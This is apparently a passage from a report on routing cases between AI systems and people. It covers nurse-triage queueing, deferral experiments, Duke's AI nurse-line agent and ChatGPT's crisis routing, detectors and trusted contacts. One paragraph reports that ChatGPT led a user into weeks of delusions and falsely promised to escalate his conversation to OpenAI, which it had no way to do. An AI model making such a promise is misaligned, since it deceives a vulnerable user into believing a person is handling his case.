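PRAIM's safety net seems to have worked much better than the Nairobi tool, and several differences could explain why. Its alerts appeared on fewer than 1% of examinations and pointed to a specific spot in the image, and further tests could show whether it was cancer. Clinicians in Nairobi had to weigh advice about a whole consultation in about 11 minutes. Their patients also had less to gain, since even a perfect tool could have prevented only about 20 treatment failures per 1,000.

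But part of the contrast comes from the choice of outcome. PRAIM counted cancers found, which is closer to Nairobi's count of better diagnoses than to its count of patients whose treatment failed. Both tools did well on the first kind of measure, and PRAIM has no results yet on the second. MASAI does report an outcome that matters to patients, and the two policies did not differ significantly in interval cancers.

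The best-supported benefit of routing in these trials is therefore that it saved radiologists' time. The saving depended on a score that put most detectable cancers into a small group of examinations, and on a radiologist still reading all the others with the software's help. For programmes short of radiologists, the time saved is a strong argument for MASAI's rule. Bertolaccini and colleagues report that an Italian guideline panel now suggests using AI to choose between one reader and two. Gommers, quoted by AJMC (2026), says the time saved might shorten waits for other patients. A programme with enough radiologists could instead keep two readers for everyone and add the marks or the safety net, which probably found most of the extra cancers.

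## Handing a case to a person: waiting, workload and what the person is told

Passing a message about chest pain to a nurse makes the patient safer only if a nurse takes it in time, whereas a screening mammogram can usually wait a day or two for its second reader.

### Why a nearly full queue delays everyone

In the imaginary clinic, the router sends nurses 1,500 of the 10,000 messages that arrive each month. Suppose the nurses can handle at most 1,600 in a 720-hour month, or one every 27 minutes. That leaves some slack on average, but a queue still forms whenever messages arrive in a rush. In a simple model of a queue, the average time from handover to completion, in hours, is

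720 / (1,600 − *n*)

where *n* is the number of messages the router sends each month.

| Messages sent to nurses | Share of capacity used | Average time to completion | Share taking over 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 75% | 1.8 hours | 11% |
| 1,500 | 94% | 7.2 hours | 57% |
| 1,580 | 99% | 36 hours | 89% |

In the model, messages arrive at random, at the same average rate day and night. The nurses are one team that works around the clock and handles one message at a time, in order of arrival. Most messages take the team less than 27 minutes, and a few take much longer. The model also has no patients who give up waiting, and its nurses work equally fast and well however long the queue is, although fatigue could change both. A clinic that closes at night would have longer waits. The figures are long-run averages. At 1,580 messages a month, the average wait would take more than a year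 to settle at 36 hours if the queue started empty.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, give a more general formula for the average wait before work on a case begins:

*ρ* / (1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *v*) / 2 × *s*

Here *ρ* is the share of capacity in use, *s* is the average handling time, and *v* measures how much handling times vary (their variance divided by the square of their average). In the clinic, *v* is 1 and *s* is 0.45 hours. The first factor is 3 at 1,200 messages, 15 at 1,500 and 79 at 1,580, which is why the last few messages add so much to the wait. If every message took exactly 27 minutes, *v* would be 0 and the wait would halve.

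Suppose an urgent message needs a nurse's answer within four hours. At 1,500 messages a month, about 55 of the 96 urgent messages that the router sends to nurses would be answered late. Nurses would miss 2 of the rest and the assistant would miss 4, for a total of 61 missed cases, compared with 40 if the assistant answered everything.

### Caps, priority and a threshold that moves

The simplest remedy is to cap deferrals. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) did this for a router that handles the task of detecting animals in photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. They chose the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy while deferring no more than 1% of images. At that limit, people would review about 1,000 images a month instead of 109,000.

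If the clinic caps deferrals at 12%, nurses get 1,200 messages. Suppose the 300 they no longer see include 4 urgent ones, and the assistant misses 2 of those. About 10 urgent messages would then be late, nurses would miss 4 and the assistant would miss 6, a total of 20 instead of 61. But a cap on the share of messages deferred doesn't limit the number deferred. If 13,000 messages arrived one month, 12% would be 1,560, and the average time would be 18 hours.

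Another remedy is to let urgent cases go first. Suppose the router marks 300 of the 1,500 messages as priority, and nurses take these first without interrupting the message they are working on. The priority messages then take about an hour on average, and almost none take more than four. The other 1,200 average 8.8 hours instead of 7.2. Priority messages would still take only about an hour at 1,580 messages a month, when nurses can barely keep up. However, an urgent message that the router fails to mark waits longer than it would without this rule.

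Software may help nurses set priorities. Xi (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence*, summarises an evaluation in which emergency nurses with an AI tool more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster.

The clinic can also change the threshold for handing over as the queue grows. The handover rule includes the harm of delay, but handing over a message also delays the ones behind it. At 1,200 messages a month, sending one more adds about 7 hours of waiting and handling across all patients. At 1,500 it adds 115 hours, and at 1,580 it adds 2,880. When the queue is long, the clinic may therefore be better off not handing over some messages that it would send to a nurse on a quiet day.

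In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) work out the best rule of this kind. It defers a question when the expected penalty for the model's error exceeds the penalty for deferring, including the future delay that deferring causes. In their tests, the penalty was 1 for an error, 0.25 for an expert's review, and 0.03 per round for each question in the queue. Without the waiting penalty, the rule would defer any question the model had less than a 75% chance of answering correctly. With it, the rule never deferred a question the model had more than about a 69% chance of answering correctly, and this limit fell as the queue grew.

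The router in those tests learned how reliable the model was from the experts' answers, which it received only for deferred questions and only after the wait. It therefore used a pessimistic estimate of the model's reliability until it had enough answers, since a router that relies on the model too early stops sending experts the cases that would reveal the mistake. This caution mattered most on medical exam questions, where the larger of the two main models was right only 79% of the time when it gave the same answer 20 times out of 20. A router that took such agreement at face value had 20 to 65 times the excess cost of the best learning router.

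Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right. Their router stops deferring to experts when the queue is full, however unreliable the model's answer is. A clinic would then need somewhere else to send patients, such as an emergency phone line. It should also exempt some messages, such as those about chest pain, from any threshold that rises with the load.

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, point out that a fixed threshold also fails on quiet days, when reviewers of social media posts sit idle while the software makes mistakes they could have caught. Their rule sends a post for review when the expected loss from leaving it to the software outweighs the congestion, estimated from the number of similar posts already waiting. In simulations, this rule did much better than rules that ignored the queue.

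Adding nurses or speeding up their work would also shorten the queue, but a clinic has to count all the work involved. At Duke University's endocrinology division, a nurse-led team reads every patient message before it reaches a doctor. According to DIHI, Duke's health innovation institute, this protects doctors' inboxes but has moved a substantial workload onto the nurses.

Having the assistant draft replies for nurses to check could lengthen the queue. Suppose checking a draft takes 15 minutes, but in one reply in 25 the nurse misses an error that later takes the team four and a half hours to fix. The average work per message falls from 27 minutes to about 26, but handling times now vary so much that, at 1,500 messages a month, the average time to completion rises from 7.2 hours to about 10. Bartolucci and Vivo also show that when a queue is long, a reviewer who wants to keep the total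 delay down should check fewer drafts and spend less time on each, which weakens human oversight when the service is under most strain.

### Telling people that the model deferred

The clinic's calculations assume that a nurse handles a deferred message exactly as she would without the AI. Bondi and colleagues tested this assumption by showing 198 people 80 photographs each, all ones their router had deferred. The model was right about half of them. Some photographs came with a note that the model had deferred, some with its prediction, some with both and some with neither.

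People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues think this message made people concentrate harder. On average across the conditions, seeing the model's prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. Compared with no message, showing only the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the prediction was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. People already tended to agree with the model on the images it got right, so showing its prediction could mislead them more than it could help.

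Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, ran a similar test with 259 clinicians, who read descriptions of hospital patients with acute breathing failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, or none of them, and each condition is treated differently. The clinicians judged three patients without AI and then six with it. For three of these six, the model made at least one prediction that the researchers had classed as potentially harmful. One randomly chosen group saw all the predictions. The other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the potentially harmful ones, about 89% of which were wrong. The table covers only the conditions with potentially harmful predictions.

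| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Model defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferring prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the deferral message to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had ticked a box confirming that it didn't mean this. The model's remaining predictions may also have drawn attention away from the one it withheld. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to compare these groups reliably.

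The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or a change of pace could explain part of the difference between the first row and the other two. The comparison between those two rows is randomised and shows almost no difference in missed treatments. Hiding a wrong prediction may therefore do little to reduce missed cases unless the message also prompts the clinician to look for the condition.

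The two experiments are compatible because their tasks differed. In the Serengeti experiment, the model deferred on the only question, so people knew they had to answer it themselves. The clinicians had three questions and got answers to some of them, which is closer to what a nurse sees when software fills in part of a form.

### Over-reliance and a diet of hard cases

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that just having the option to consult an AI nearly eliminated people's willingness to suspend judgment, and paying them for accuracy did not restore it. Advice also nearly doubled their confidence. A nurse who receives a case with a suggested answer may therefore be less likely to pass it on to a doctor when she should.

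Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, warn that radiologists may also look too briefly at mammograms in which software found nothing suspicious, as may have happened with PRAIM's "normal" tag. They note that in the MASAI trial, radiologists looked at each examination first without the software's marks, then with them. A clinic could do the same by showing the model's answer only after the nurse has recorded her own.

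People who get only deferred cases also see much harder cases than usual, so they are likely to be less accurate than their record suggests. In the data that Bondi and colleagues used to design their router, individual volunteers labelled Serengeti images correctly about 96% of the time, compared with about 60% for the people in the experiment. The two groups were different people, and the researchers had selected the experiment's images to balance the model's right and wrong answers, but the difficulty of the images probably explains most of the gap.

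Both experiments took participants about half an hour or less, so they can't show whether months of difficult cases improve or weaken a person's skill. Mixing in ordinary messages would give nurses practice at recognising what is normal. But adding 50 such messages to the clinic's 1,500 would double the average completion time to 14.4 hours, so the clinic would have to send them fewer other messages.

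### What to pass on with the case

Suppose the assistant hands a nurse the message from the woman whose calf has been sore since a long flight. If its note reads only "low confidence", the nurse has to start again. It would be better for the assistant to write that it can't rule out a blood clot because it has no information on whether the leg is swollen or the woman is short of breath. The nurse then knows what to ask and is less likely to assume that the assistant has ruled out a clot.

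The note should include the patient's own words, the time she wrote, any questions the assistant asked and her answers. It should keep these facts separate from the model's guess, which the nurse can open later. A long summary would add to the nurse's handling time and so to everyone's wait.

Putting a message in a queue doesn't make any particular nurse responsible for it, so the software should record who accepts the case and when, and alert a named supervisor if nobody has accepted it by a deadline. Until someone accepts the case, the patient needs to know that no one has read her message, when to expect a reply, and which symptoms mean she should call an ambulance instead of waiting.

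### One therapist for both steps

Some services can avoid the handover. In England's talking-therapy service, patients who move up from light to intensive treatment usually change therapist and often wait again. But about half of the therapists who provide intensive cognitive behavioural therapy have also trained in the lighter kind. In *Blending low- and high-intensity cognitive–behavioural therapy in NHS Talking Therapies* (Thew, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025), ten of these therapists treated 43 patients, moving between the two kinds as needed. The patients had problems, such as long-lasting symptoms or a physical illness, that made them less likely to recover with light treatment alone.

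Thew and colleagues compared 37 patients who received the blended treatment with 171 similar patients who had received the usual light treatment followed by intensive treatment. The blended treatment averaged 148 days and 11.2 sessions, compared with 269 days and 15.5 sessions for the usual approach. Recovery was more common with the blended treatment (54.1% against 44.7%), but so was getting worse (13.5% against 6.5%). With so few patients, chance could explain either difference in outcomes.

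The study was not randomised, and the comparison probably exaggerates the time saved, because everyone in the comparison group had gone on to intensive treatment, while some of the blended group might have recovered with light treatment alone. The blended approach took about as long (149 days against 138) and used three more sessions when compared with all similar patients who started with light treatment, whether or not they later moved to intensive treatment. Fewer patients dropped out of the blended approach (22.9% against 43.6%), though this difference was not significant when the researchers matched more patients to each case.

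The approach also uses a highly trained therapist for work that someone with less training could do, so it makes most sense for patients who will probably need both kinds of treatment. Therapists said it helped them keep up their skills in less intensive treatment, which most stop using once they qualify for intensive work.

### Duke's cancer nurse line

In December 2026, Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina announced that an AI voice agent would answer calls to its nurse line at all eight of its locations. The agent, Sage, from Ellipsis Health, collects information from callers and filters out requests that aren't clinical, such as questions about appointments. *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reports that a pilot cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds. *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload* (Yesil,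 2026) reports that the share fell from 75% to 26% and that the agent is expected to save 7,200 staff hours a year.

If the nurse line was close to capacity, a cut this large could greatly shorten the wait for patients with serious side effects. But these figures measure workload. Yesil gives no safety results and warns that fewer calls to nurses do not mean safer decisions. A chemotherapy patient calling about an appointment may mention a slight fever, which can be the first sign of a life-threatening infection.

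About 490 of every 1,000 calls no longer go straight to a nurse. To judge whether that is safe, Duke would need to know how many of those callers had symptoms that a nurse should have heard about, how long they waited to reach one, and how many hung up first. It would also need to compare emergency visits and admissions for infection before and after the change, because some patients the agent misjudges will never call back.

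## Routing chatbot users who may be in crisis

Duke's voice agent can pass callers to nurses, but a general-purpose chatbot has no one to pass users to unless the company arranges it. Many people still turn to chatbots when they are desperate. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimates from OpenAI's figures that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT.

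### OpenAI's safety routing

On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT's existing router would soon send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI chose reasoning models because, in its tests, they followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

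By the end of that month, OpenAI was testing the switch. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the router judges each message separately and that the switch is temporary. He described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which is broader than acute distress.

In October, OpenAI changed its routing so that sensitive messages from people using the automatic setting or a non-reasoning model go to GPT-5 Instant, which gives them a helpful reply sooner (*Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI*, 2025). Giving up some reasoning for speed can be right under the handover rule, because waiting also does harm. But it is unclear whether GPT-5 Instant answers people in distress as well as a reasoning model does, because the scores OpenAI published that month compare two versions of GPT-5 Instant with each other.

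A system that judges messages one at a time can miss signs of risk from earlier conversations. A question about the maximum dose of a medicine looks ordinary unless the system knows that the same user wrote last week that she wanted to die. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced *safety summaries*, short notes in which a model records earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them to adjust its answers in later conversations, but they don't affect which model responds.

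In OpenAI's internal tests of cases where risk emerged over several conversations, safe responses rose by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, but if the model had previously responded safely in half of the suicide and self-harm cases, a 39% rise would still leave about three in ten without a safe response. The summaries can also prolong a false alarm beyond the message that caused it. They scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors.

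### Routes that lead to people

By late 2026, ChatGPT also had several ways to bring in a person. Parents who link their account to a teenager's may get an alert if the system and trained reviewers see signs of serious self-harm. Since May 2026, adults have been able to name one other adult as a contact. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the steps:

1. An automated monitor flags a conversation in which the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests serious danger.
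2. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person.
3. A small team of trained reviewers assesses the situation, with the aim of finishing in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers see a serious concern, the contact gets a short message that self-harm came up, without any of the chat.

This works only for people who set it up in advance and whose contact accepted the invitation. NPR warns that the setup may be hard for someone already in crisis.

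OpenAI handles threats to other people differently. According to its *Helping people when they need it most*, a small team reviews these conversations and can ban the user. OpenAI also refers some cases to the police, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that the company counted more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. In OpenAI's description, none of these routes ends with a clinician taking over the conversation.

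In December 2025, Anthropic described a lighter intervention for its Claude app. When a classifier detects signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the app shows a banner with links to helplines where the user can reach a person, and the model the user chose keeps answering.

### Switching without telling the user

Many ChatGPT users objected when they discovered the switch. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the app did not notify people when it changed models. It also reported one user's technical analysis, which found that the app sent harmless emotional or personal messages, and questions about the chatbot's persona, to the stricter model. Critics found this patronising and said it blurred the line between protecting children and restricting everyone.

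Turley replied that the switch lasts only as long as the sensitive messages do, and that ChatGPT will tell users which model is active if they ask. The first point answers the worry about losing a preferred model well, but the second is weaker because users who don't know about the switch have no reason to ask.

A chatbot can also give a false account of how it works. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, examines the transcripts of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT had led into weeks of delusions. When Brooks asked it to report the problem, ChatGPT promised to escalate the conversation to OpenAI for review, which it had no way to do. A user who believes such a promise thinks a person is handling the case when nobody is. The app itself should therefore use the router's records to show when a user has been switched to another model or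 handed over to a person.

Announcing the switch could also do some harm, because a person in distress might feel judged or reword the next message to avoid being switched. A small label on each reply would show users which model wrote it without interrupting them.

### What the 65–80% fall measures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (late October 2025) reported that replies falling short of the company's standards had become 65–80% less common across several mental-health topics. OpenAI credits a model update alone for the declines in conversations showing signs of psychosis or mania (65%) and emotional reliance on the chatbot (about 80%). It credits the new model and "additional safeguards" together for the decline in conversations about suicide and self-harm (65%), so the router's contribution is unknown.

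OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions of GPT-5 Instant on deliberately difficult prompts. In conversations about self-harm intent, the share of replies that broke OpenAI's rules fell from 12.6% to 6.7%. This comparison doesn't isolate the router's effect either.

Comparing GPT-5 Instant with GPT-4o gives a better idea of what routing could add. After the update, GPT-5 Instant was both the default model and the router's destination, so routing mattered most for people who had chosen an older model such as GPT-4o. In difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. If the router caught 80% of such messages, GPT-4o users would get about 42% fewer undesired answers. This estimate assumes the missed messages are typical, but they are probably subtle ones that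 GPT-4o also handles badly. The ratings are also uncertain, because the clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

### Two hundred crises in 100,000 conversations

Suppose 100,000 conversations include 200 in which the user is in crisis. A detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%.

| | Crisis | No crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | 190 | 1,996 | 2,186 |
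| Detector does not flag it | 10 | 97,804 | 97,814 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

The detector misses only 10 crises, but fewer than one in eleven of its flags identifies a real crisis. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and compares it to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Real crises may be even rarer. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, 100,000 messages would include 50 with such signs. The same detector would find 47 or 48 of them and raise about 42 false alarms for each one it found.

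In the original example, specificity would have to reach 99.8% for half the flags to be real. Raising the detector's threshold usually brings specificity closer to that level, but it also causes the detector to miss more crises. If reaching 99.8% specificity lowered sensitivity to 80%, the detector would raise about 200 false alarms and miss 40 crises instead of 10.

All these counts depend on people agreeing on what a crisis is. In *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025), four experts labeled 206 messages and agreed only moderately. When one expert saw an anxiety crisis, another saw no crisis about half the time. They rarely disagreed in this way about suicidal thoughts. A detector's reported accuracy therefore depends partly on which kinds of crisis it has to find.

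### What happens to a false alarm

Whether 1,996 false alarms are acceptable depends on where they go.

| Destination | Effect of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| Another model | One reply that may be slower, more cautious or patronising |
| Helpline number | A notice that the user can ignore |
| Human reviewer | Lost reviewing time, and a stranger reads a private conversation |
| Relative or friend | A frightening message, and a disclosure that the user can't take back |

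Switching models is a small enough step that a loose threshold makes sense, provided the second model also handles ordinary messages well. Showing a helpline number is an even smaller step, though people who see it too often may stop noticing it. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refer Americans to 988, people in Britain to Samaritans, and others to an international directory, but no one takes on the case until the user calls.

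Human review takes a lot of staff time. Spending five minutes on each of the 2,186 flagged conversations would take 182 hours. Spending five minutes a week on each of the million people in NPR's estimate would take about 2,400 full-time reviewers, not counting false alarms. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up, so OpenAI may meet its one-hour target only if its software sends reviewers a small share of these conversations.

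In return, reviewers can stop false alarms. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains that people review flags of possible violence because software can miss a user's intent, and that they can dismiss a case or send it for closer review. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of real crises and dismiss 95% of false alarms. If every user had a trusted contact, 171 contacts would get a justified alert and about 100 a mistaken one. Missed crises would rise from 10 to 29.

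The message sent to a trusted contact is alarming. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT adds 'Trusted Contacts' for an extra layer of safety* quotes one that mentions suicide and "a serious safety concern". OpenAI concedes that an alert may not reflect exactly what the person is going through. A needless alert might start a helpful conversation, or it might lead the user to hide their feelings from the chatbot and the contact. Referring a user to the police is more drastic, and a mistaken referral could bring officers to someone's door.

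One detector can serve all these destinations if each has its own threshold. A low score could be enough to switch models and a higher one to show a helpline, while reviewers would see only the conversations with the highest scores. A service that used one threshold for everything would either send reviewers more conversations than they can handle or withhold a safeguard that is easy to provide from people who need it.

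### How models answer people in crisis

Switching models helps only if the second one answers better. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues measured how much models differ by giving five of them 2,044 messages from public mental-health datasets, three times each, for a total of 30,660 replies. GPT-4o mini labeled each message as one of six kinds of crisis or as no crisis, then scored every reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 using criteria that the research team had written with psychologists and people with lived experience.

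Harmful replies were rare overall, from 0.26% for GPT-5 nano to 2.79% for Grok 4 Fast. On messages about self-harm the rates were 1.2% and 17.5%, so averages over all messages greatly understated the danger on these. GPT-4o mini, an older small model from OpenAI, scored 3.6 or less on about 30% of its replies to suicidal messages, compared with fewer than 2% for the newer GPT-5 nano. Routing such messages from the older model to the newer one could therefore help a lot.

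GPT-4o mini graded its own replies as well as the other models'. On a sample that two people also rated, its scores were within a point of theirs 84% of the time, while the two people were within a point of each other 95% of the time. The models also saw each message without any earlier conversation, so the results don't cover risk that builds gradually, which OpenAI's safety summaries address.

In *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs* (Shah, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), four licensed therapists wrote statements that would oblige an American therapist to stop and assess the danger, and mental-health professionals coded 180 replies from six companies' models. Claude 3.7 named the risk explicitly in every reply. The models from OpenAI, xAI and Meta did so in fewer than half of their replies, although OpenAI's always expressed empathy. With 30 replies per model, small differences mean little,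 and all six companies have since released newer models. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that an MIT lab found that a newer OpenAI model performed significantly better in simulated mental-health crises.

These studies tested models, not complete services. An app with a good model can still fail if its detector misses a message or its alert never arrives. Common Sense Media, an American child-safety group, tested ChatGPT's version for teenagers in 2026 and found that its protections did not work as promised (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). The group rated the product an unacceptable risk after it failed in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) describes the failure most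 relevant to routing. Tests like these can show that an alert sometimes fails, but estimating how often takes far more conversations.

### Fixed triggers and learned classifiers

A chatbot can detect a crisis with a fixed trigger, such as a list of phrases that always bring up a helpline, or with a classifier trained on examples. Anyone can inspect a list and predict what it will do. But a list that includes "kill myself" will miss a user who writes that her family would be better off without her, and it may flag a user who uses the phrase as a joke.

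Some designs let an emergency check bypass the answering model. *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (Guan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes Healink, an assistant for patients who have gone home after treatment. One of its modules reads each message first and intercepts those about life-threatening emergencies before the rest of the system runs. Some of the researchers work for Distinct Healthcare, a company in Shenzhen.

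The bypass is a sensible design, but the main tests don't show how well it works. The researchers scored answers to 400 real follow-up questions, and doctors compared answers to 85 questions without knowing who wrote each answer. The patients all had a diagnosis and a current prescription, and most of their questions were probably routine. A high score for answer quality doesn't show how many emergencies would fail to trigger the bypass.

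Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) compared fixed rules with a language model's judgement in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*. They checked a chatbot's replies after they were written and did not route users' messages. Two trainee clinical psychologists settled on four rules, one of which requires a crisis resource in any reply to a user who is in crisis or discussing self-harm. A language model answered 15 factual questions about each conversation, a text search looked for the numbers 988 and 911, and the rules then determined the outcome. For comparison, the same model read the rules and judged conversations directly.

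The fixed rules raised more false crisis alarms than the model acting as judge (48.1% versus 28.4%). One likely reason is that the system treats any uncertain sign of crisis as real. Lyu and colleagues have no evidence on whether this caution catches crises that other policies would miss. In another test, on 500 harmless prompts that looked risky, revising the rules and the factual questions raised the share of blocked replies from 6% to 16%. Most of the increase came from the new wording of the questions and only a small part from the rules, so a system with fixed rules can still behave unpredictably if a model supplies the facts.

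The judge made a different kind of mistake. It marked 55 of 65 replies that already contained a crisis resource as needing one, an error that a text search can't make. This suggests using a learned classifier to recognise that someone is in danger, and a fixed rule to make sure that the right crisis line number then appears. Nobody has yet deployed the system that Lyu and colleagues tested, so its effect on users is unknown.

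Adding a phrase list to a classifier may help less than it seems. Suppose a list catches 60% of crises and wrongly flags 0.5% of other conversations. If its mistakes were unrelated to those of the detector in the earlier example, the list would catch 6 of the 10 crises the detector missed and add about 490 false alarms. But a list catches explicit statements, which a classifier rarely misses. The 10 missed crises were probably expressed indirectly, so the list might catch none of them. It would then be useful mainly as a backup in case the classifier breaks or a new version performs worse.

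### Legal duties to refer

American therapists who hear a credible threat of suicide or violence often have a legal duty to act. Shah and colleagues noted in 2025 that chatbots had no equivalent duty, and that neither US guidance on medical software nor the EU's AI Act clearly covered general-purpose chatbots that people use for emotional support.

Two American states have since begun to fill the gap. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect users' expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to refer those users to a crisis service. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol that includes such a referral and to publish its details. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many referral notices they issued. Both laws define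 the chatbots they cover by the ability to act as a companion, so people can dispute whether the laws apply to a general assistant.

Under both laws, an operator can meet the duty to refer by showing a notice with a helpline number, and no person has to take the case. An operator could therefore comply by showing the number to almost everyone who sounds unhappy. California's annual count of referrals would then be high, but it would not include the users whose crisis the software missed.

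## How routing fails when cases, models or people change

In the imaginary clinic, routing works because the 1,500 messages that go to nurses each month include 36 of the 40 urgent ones the assistant would miss. If the router still defers 15% of messages a year later, but the 1,500 include only 12 of those 40, the assistant will miss the other 28. Nurses will miss 5% of the 72 urgent messages they read, or 3.6. Total misses will rise from 8.8 to 31.6, not far below the 35.5 expected if the clinic picked 1,500 messages at random. The deferral rate, the nurses' workload and the queue length will not have changed.

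The handover rule compares *e*₁ × *H* with *e*₂ × *H* + *c* + *d*, and a router estimates these terms from past records. Which estimates become inaccurate depends on whether the cases, the models or the people change.

| Change | What goes wrong in the rule | Sign the clinic might see |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of case | *e*₁ is higher than the router estimates | Unfamiliar words or topics, often with the same deferral rate |
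| More urgent cases | The chance of urgency behind *e*₁ × *H* is too low, and *d* grows | More urgent messages in the nurses' queue, and longer waits |
| A replaced model | *e*₁ describes the old model's mistakes | A jump in the deferral rate, or nothing |
| New or tired staff | *e*₂ is out of date, and slower work raises *d* | Perhaps a longer queue |
| Records shaped by earlier routing | *e*₁ and *e*₂ both come from a selected set of cases | None |

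Suppose patients start taking a new drug with a rare, dangerous side effect that feels like indigestion. The assistant classifies their messages as routine with high confidence, so the router leaves them with the assistant instead of sending them to a human expert. The deferral rate doesn't change, though someone might notice the drug's name appearing in messages.

A change in how often messages are urgent is easier to see. Suppose a winter outbreak doubles the number of urgent messages to 400 in 10,000, but each one reads like past urgent messages. The odds that a message is urgent are then about twice what the assistant's probability implies. If the assistant gives a message a 3% chance of being urgent, the true chance is about 6%, above the 5% threshold for nurse review in the earlier example. If the router defers the same shares of urgent and other messages as before, nurses get 1,567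 messages instead of 1,500, and twice as many of them are urgent. In the simple queue model, those 67 extra messages raise the average time to completion from 7.2 hours to about 22.

Replacing the model can make the service worse even if the new model is better. Suppose the new assistant would miss 30 urgent messages when working alone, but the router, trained on the old assistant's mistakes, sends nurses only 12 of them. If nurses still get 96 urgent messages in total, the assistant misses 18 and the nurses miss 4.8, for a total of 22.8 misses, compared with 8.8 before the upgrade.

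The theory behind learned routers mostly does not address these changes. Montreuil and colleagues compare policies under a fixed distribution of cases, and they state that changes in experts' behaviour or availability would need a different analysis. Conformal guarantees also stop holding when cases change, because they assume that new cases resemble the old ones. Several of these changes may have occurred together when the back-pain score that had helped patients in ten English practices failed in later trials.

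### Confident errors on unfamiliar images

A confidence threshold protects patients only if the model becomes less confident when it becomes less accurate. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* tested this by measuring how far the accuracy–coverage curves of real models fall below an ideal curve, where coverage is the share of cases the model keeps. If a model is right on 90% of cases, an ideal confidence score would let it keep 90% of them without error. Above 90% coverage it has to keep wrong answers too, so its accuracy at coverage *c* is 0.9 / *c*.

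The researchers trained models on clean data and tested them on altered data. They sheared, rotated and moved a toy dataset, and also used CIFAR-10C, which contains small photographs with artificial damage at five levels of severity. For a natural shift, they used Camelyon17, a cancer-detection dataset whose test images come from a different hospital system than the training images. The curves fell further below their ideal as the shift grew, so abstention no longer picked out the hard cases.

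The ideal depends on the model's accuracy on the same images, so the gap reflects more than a drop in accuracy. But a model that makes more errors also has more errors to rank wrongly, so the gap could widen somewhat even if the score ranked answers as well as before.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of 16 image models on four sets of satellite and aerial pictures. The researchers added synthetic cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity, then measured how much accuracy each model gained by abstaining on the 10% of images where it was least confident. The gain shrank towards zero as severity increased. For four models it became slightly negative, so abstaining at random would have worked better.

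This result needs careful interpretation because average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% at the third grade of cloud and 15% at the fifth. Even a perfect ranking, which would use every abstention on a wrong answer, leaves little to gain when accuracy is that low. Abstaining on a tenth of the images would raise accuracy on the rest from 84% to 93% for clean images, but only from 15% to 17% under the heaviest cloud.

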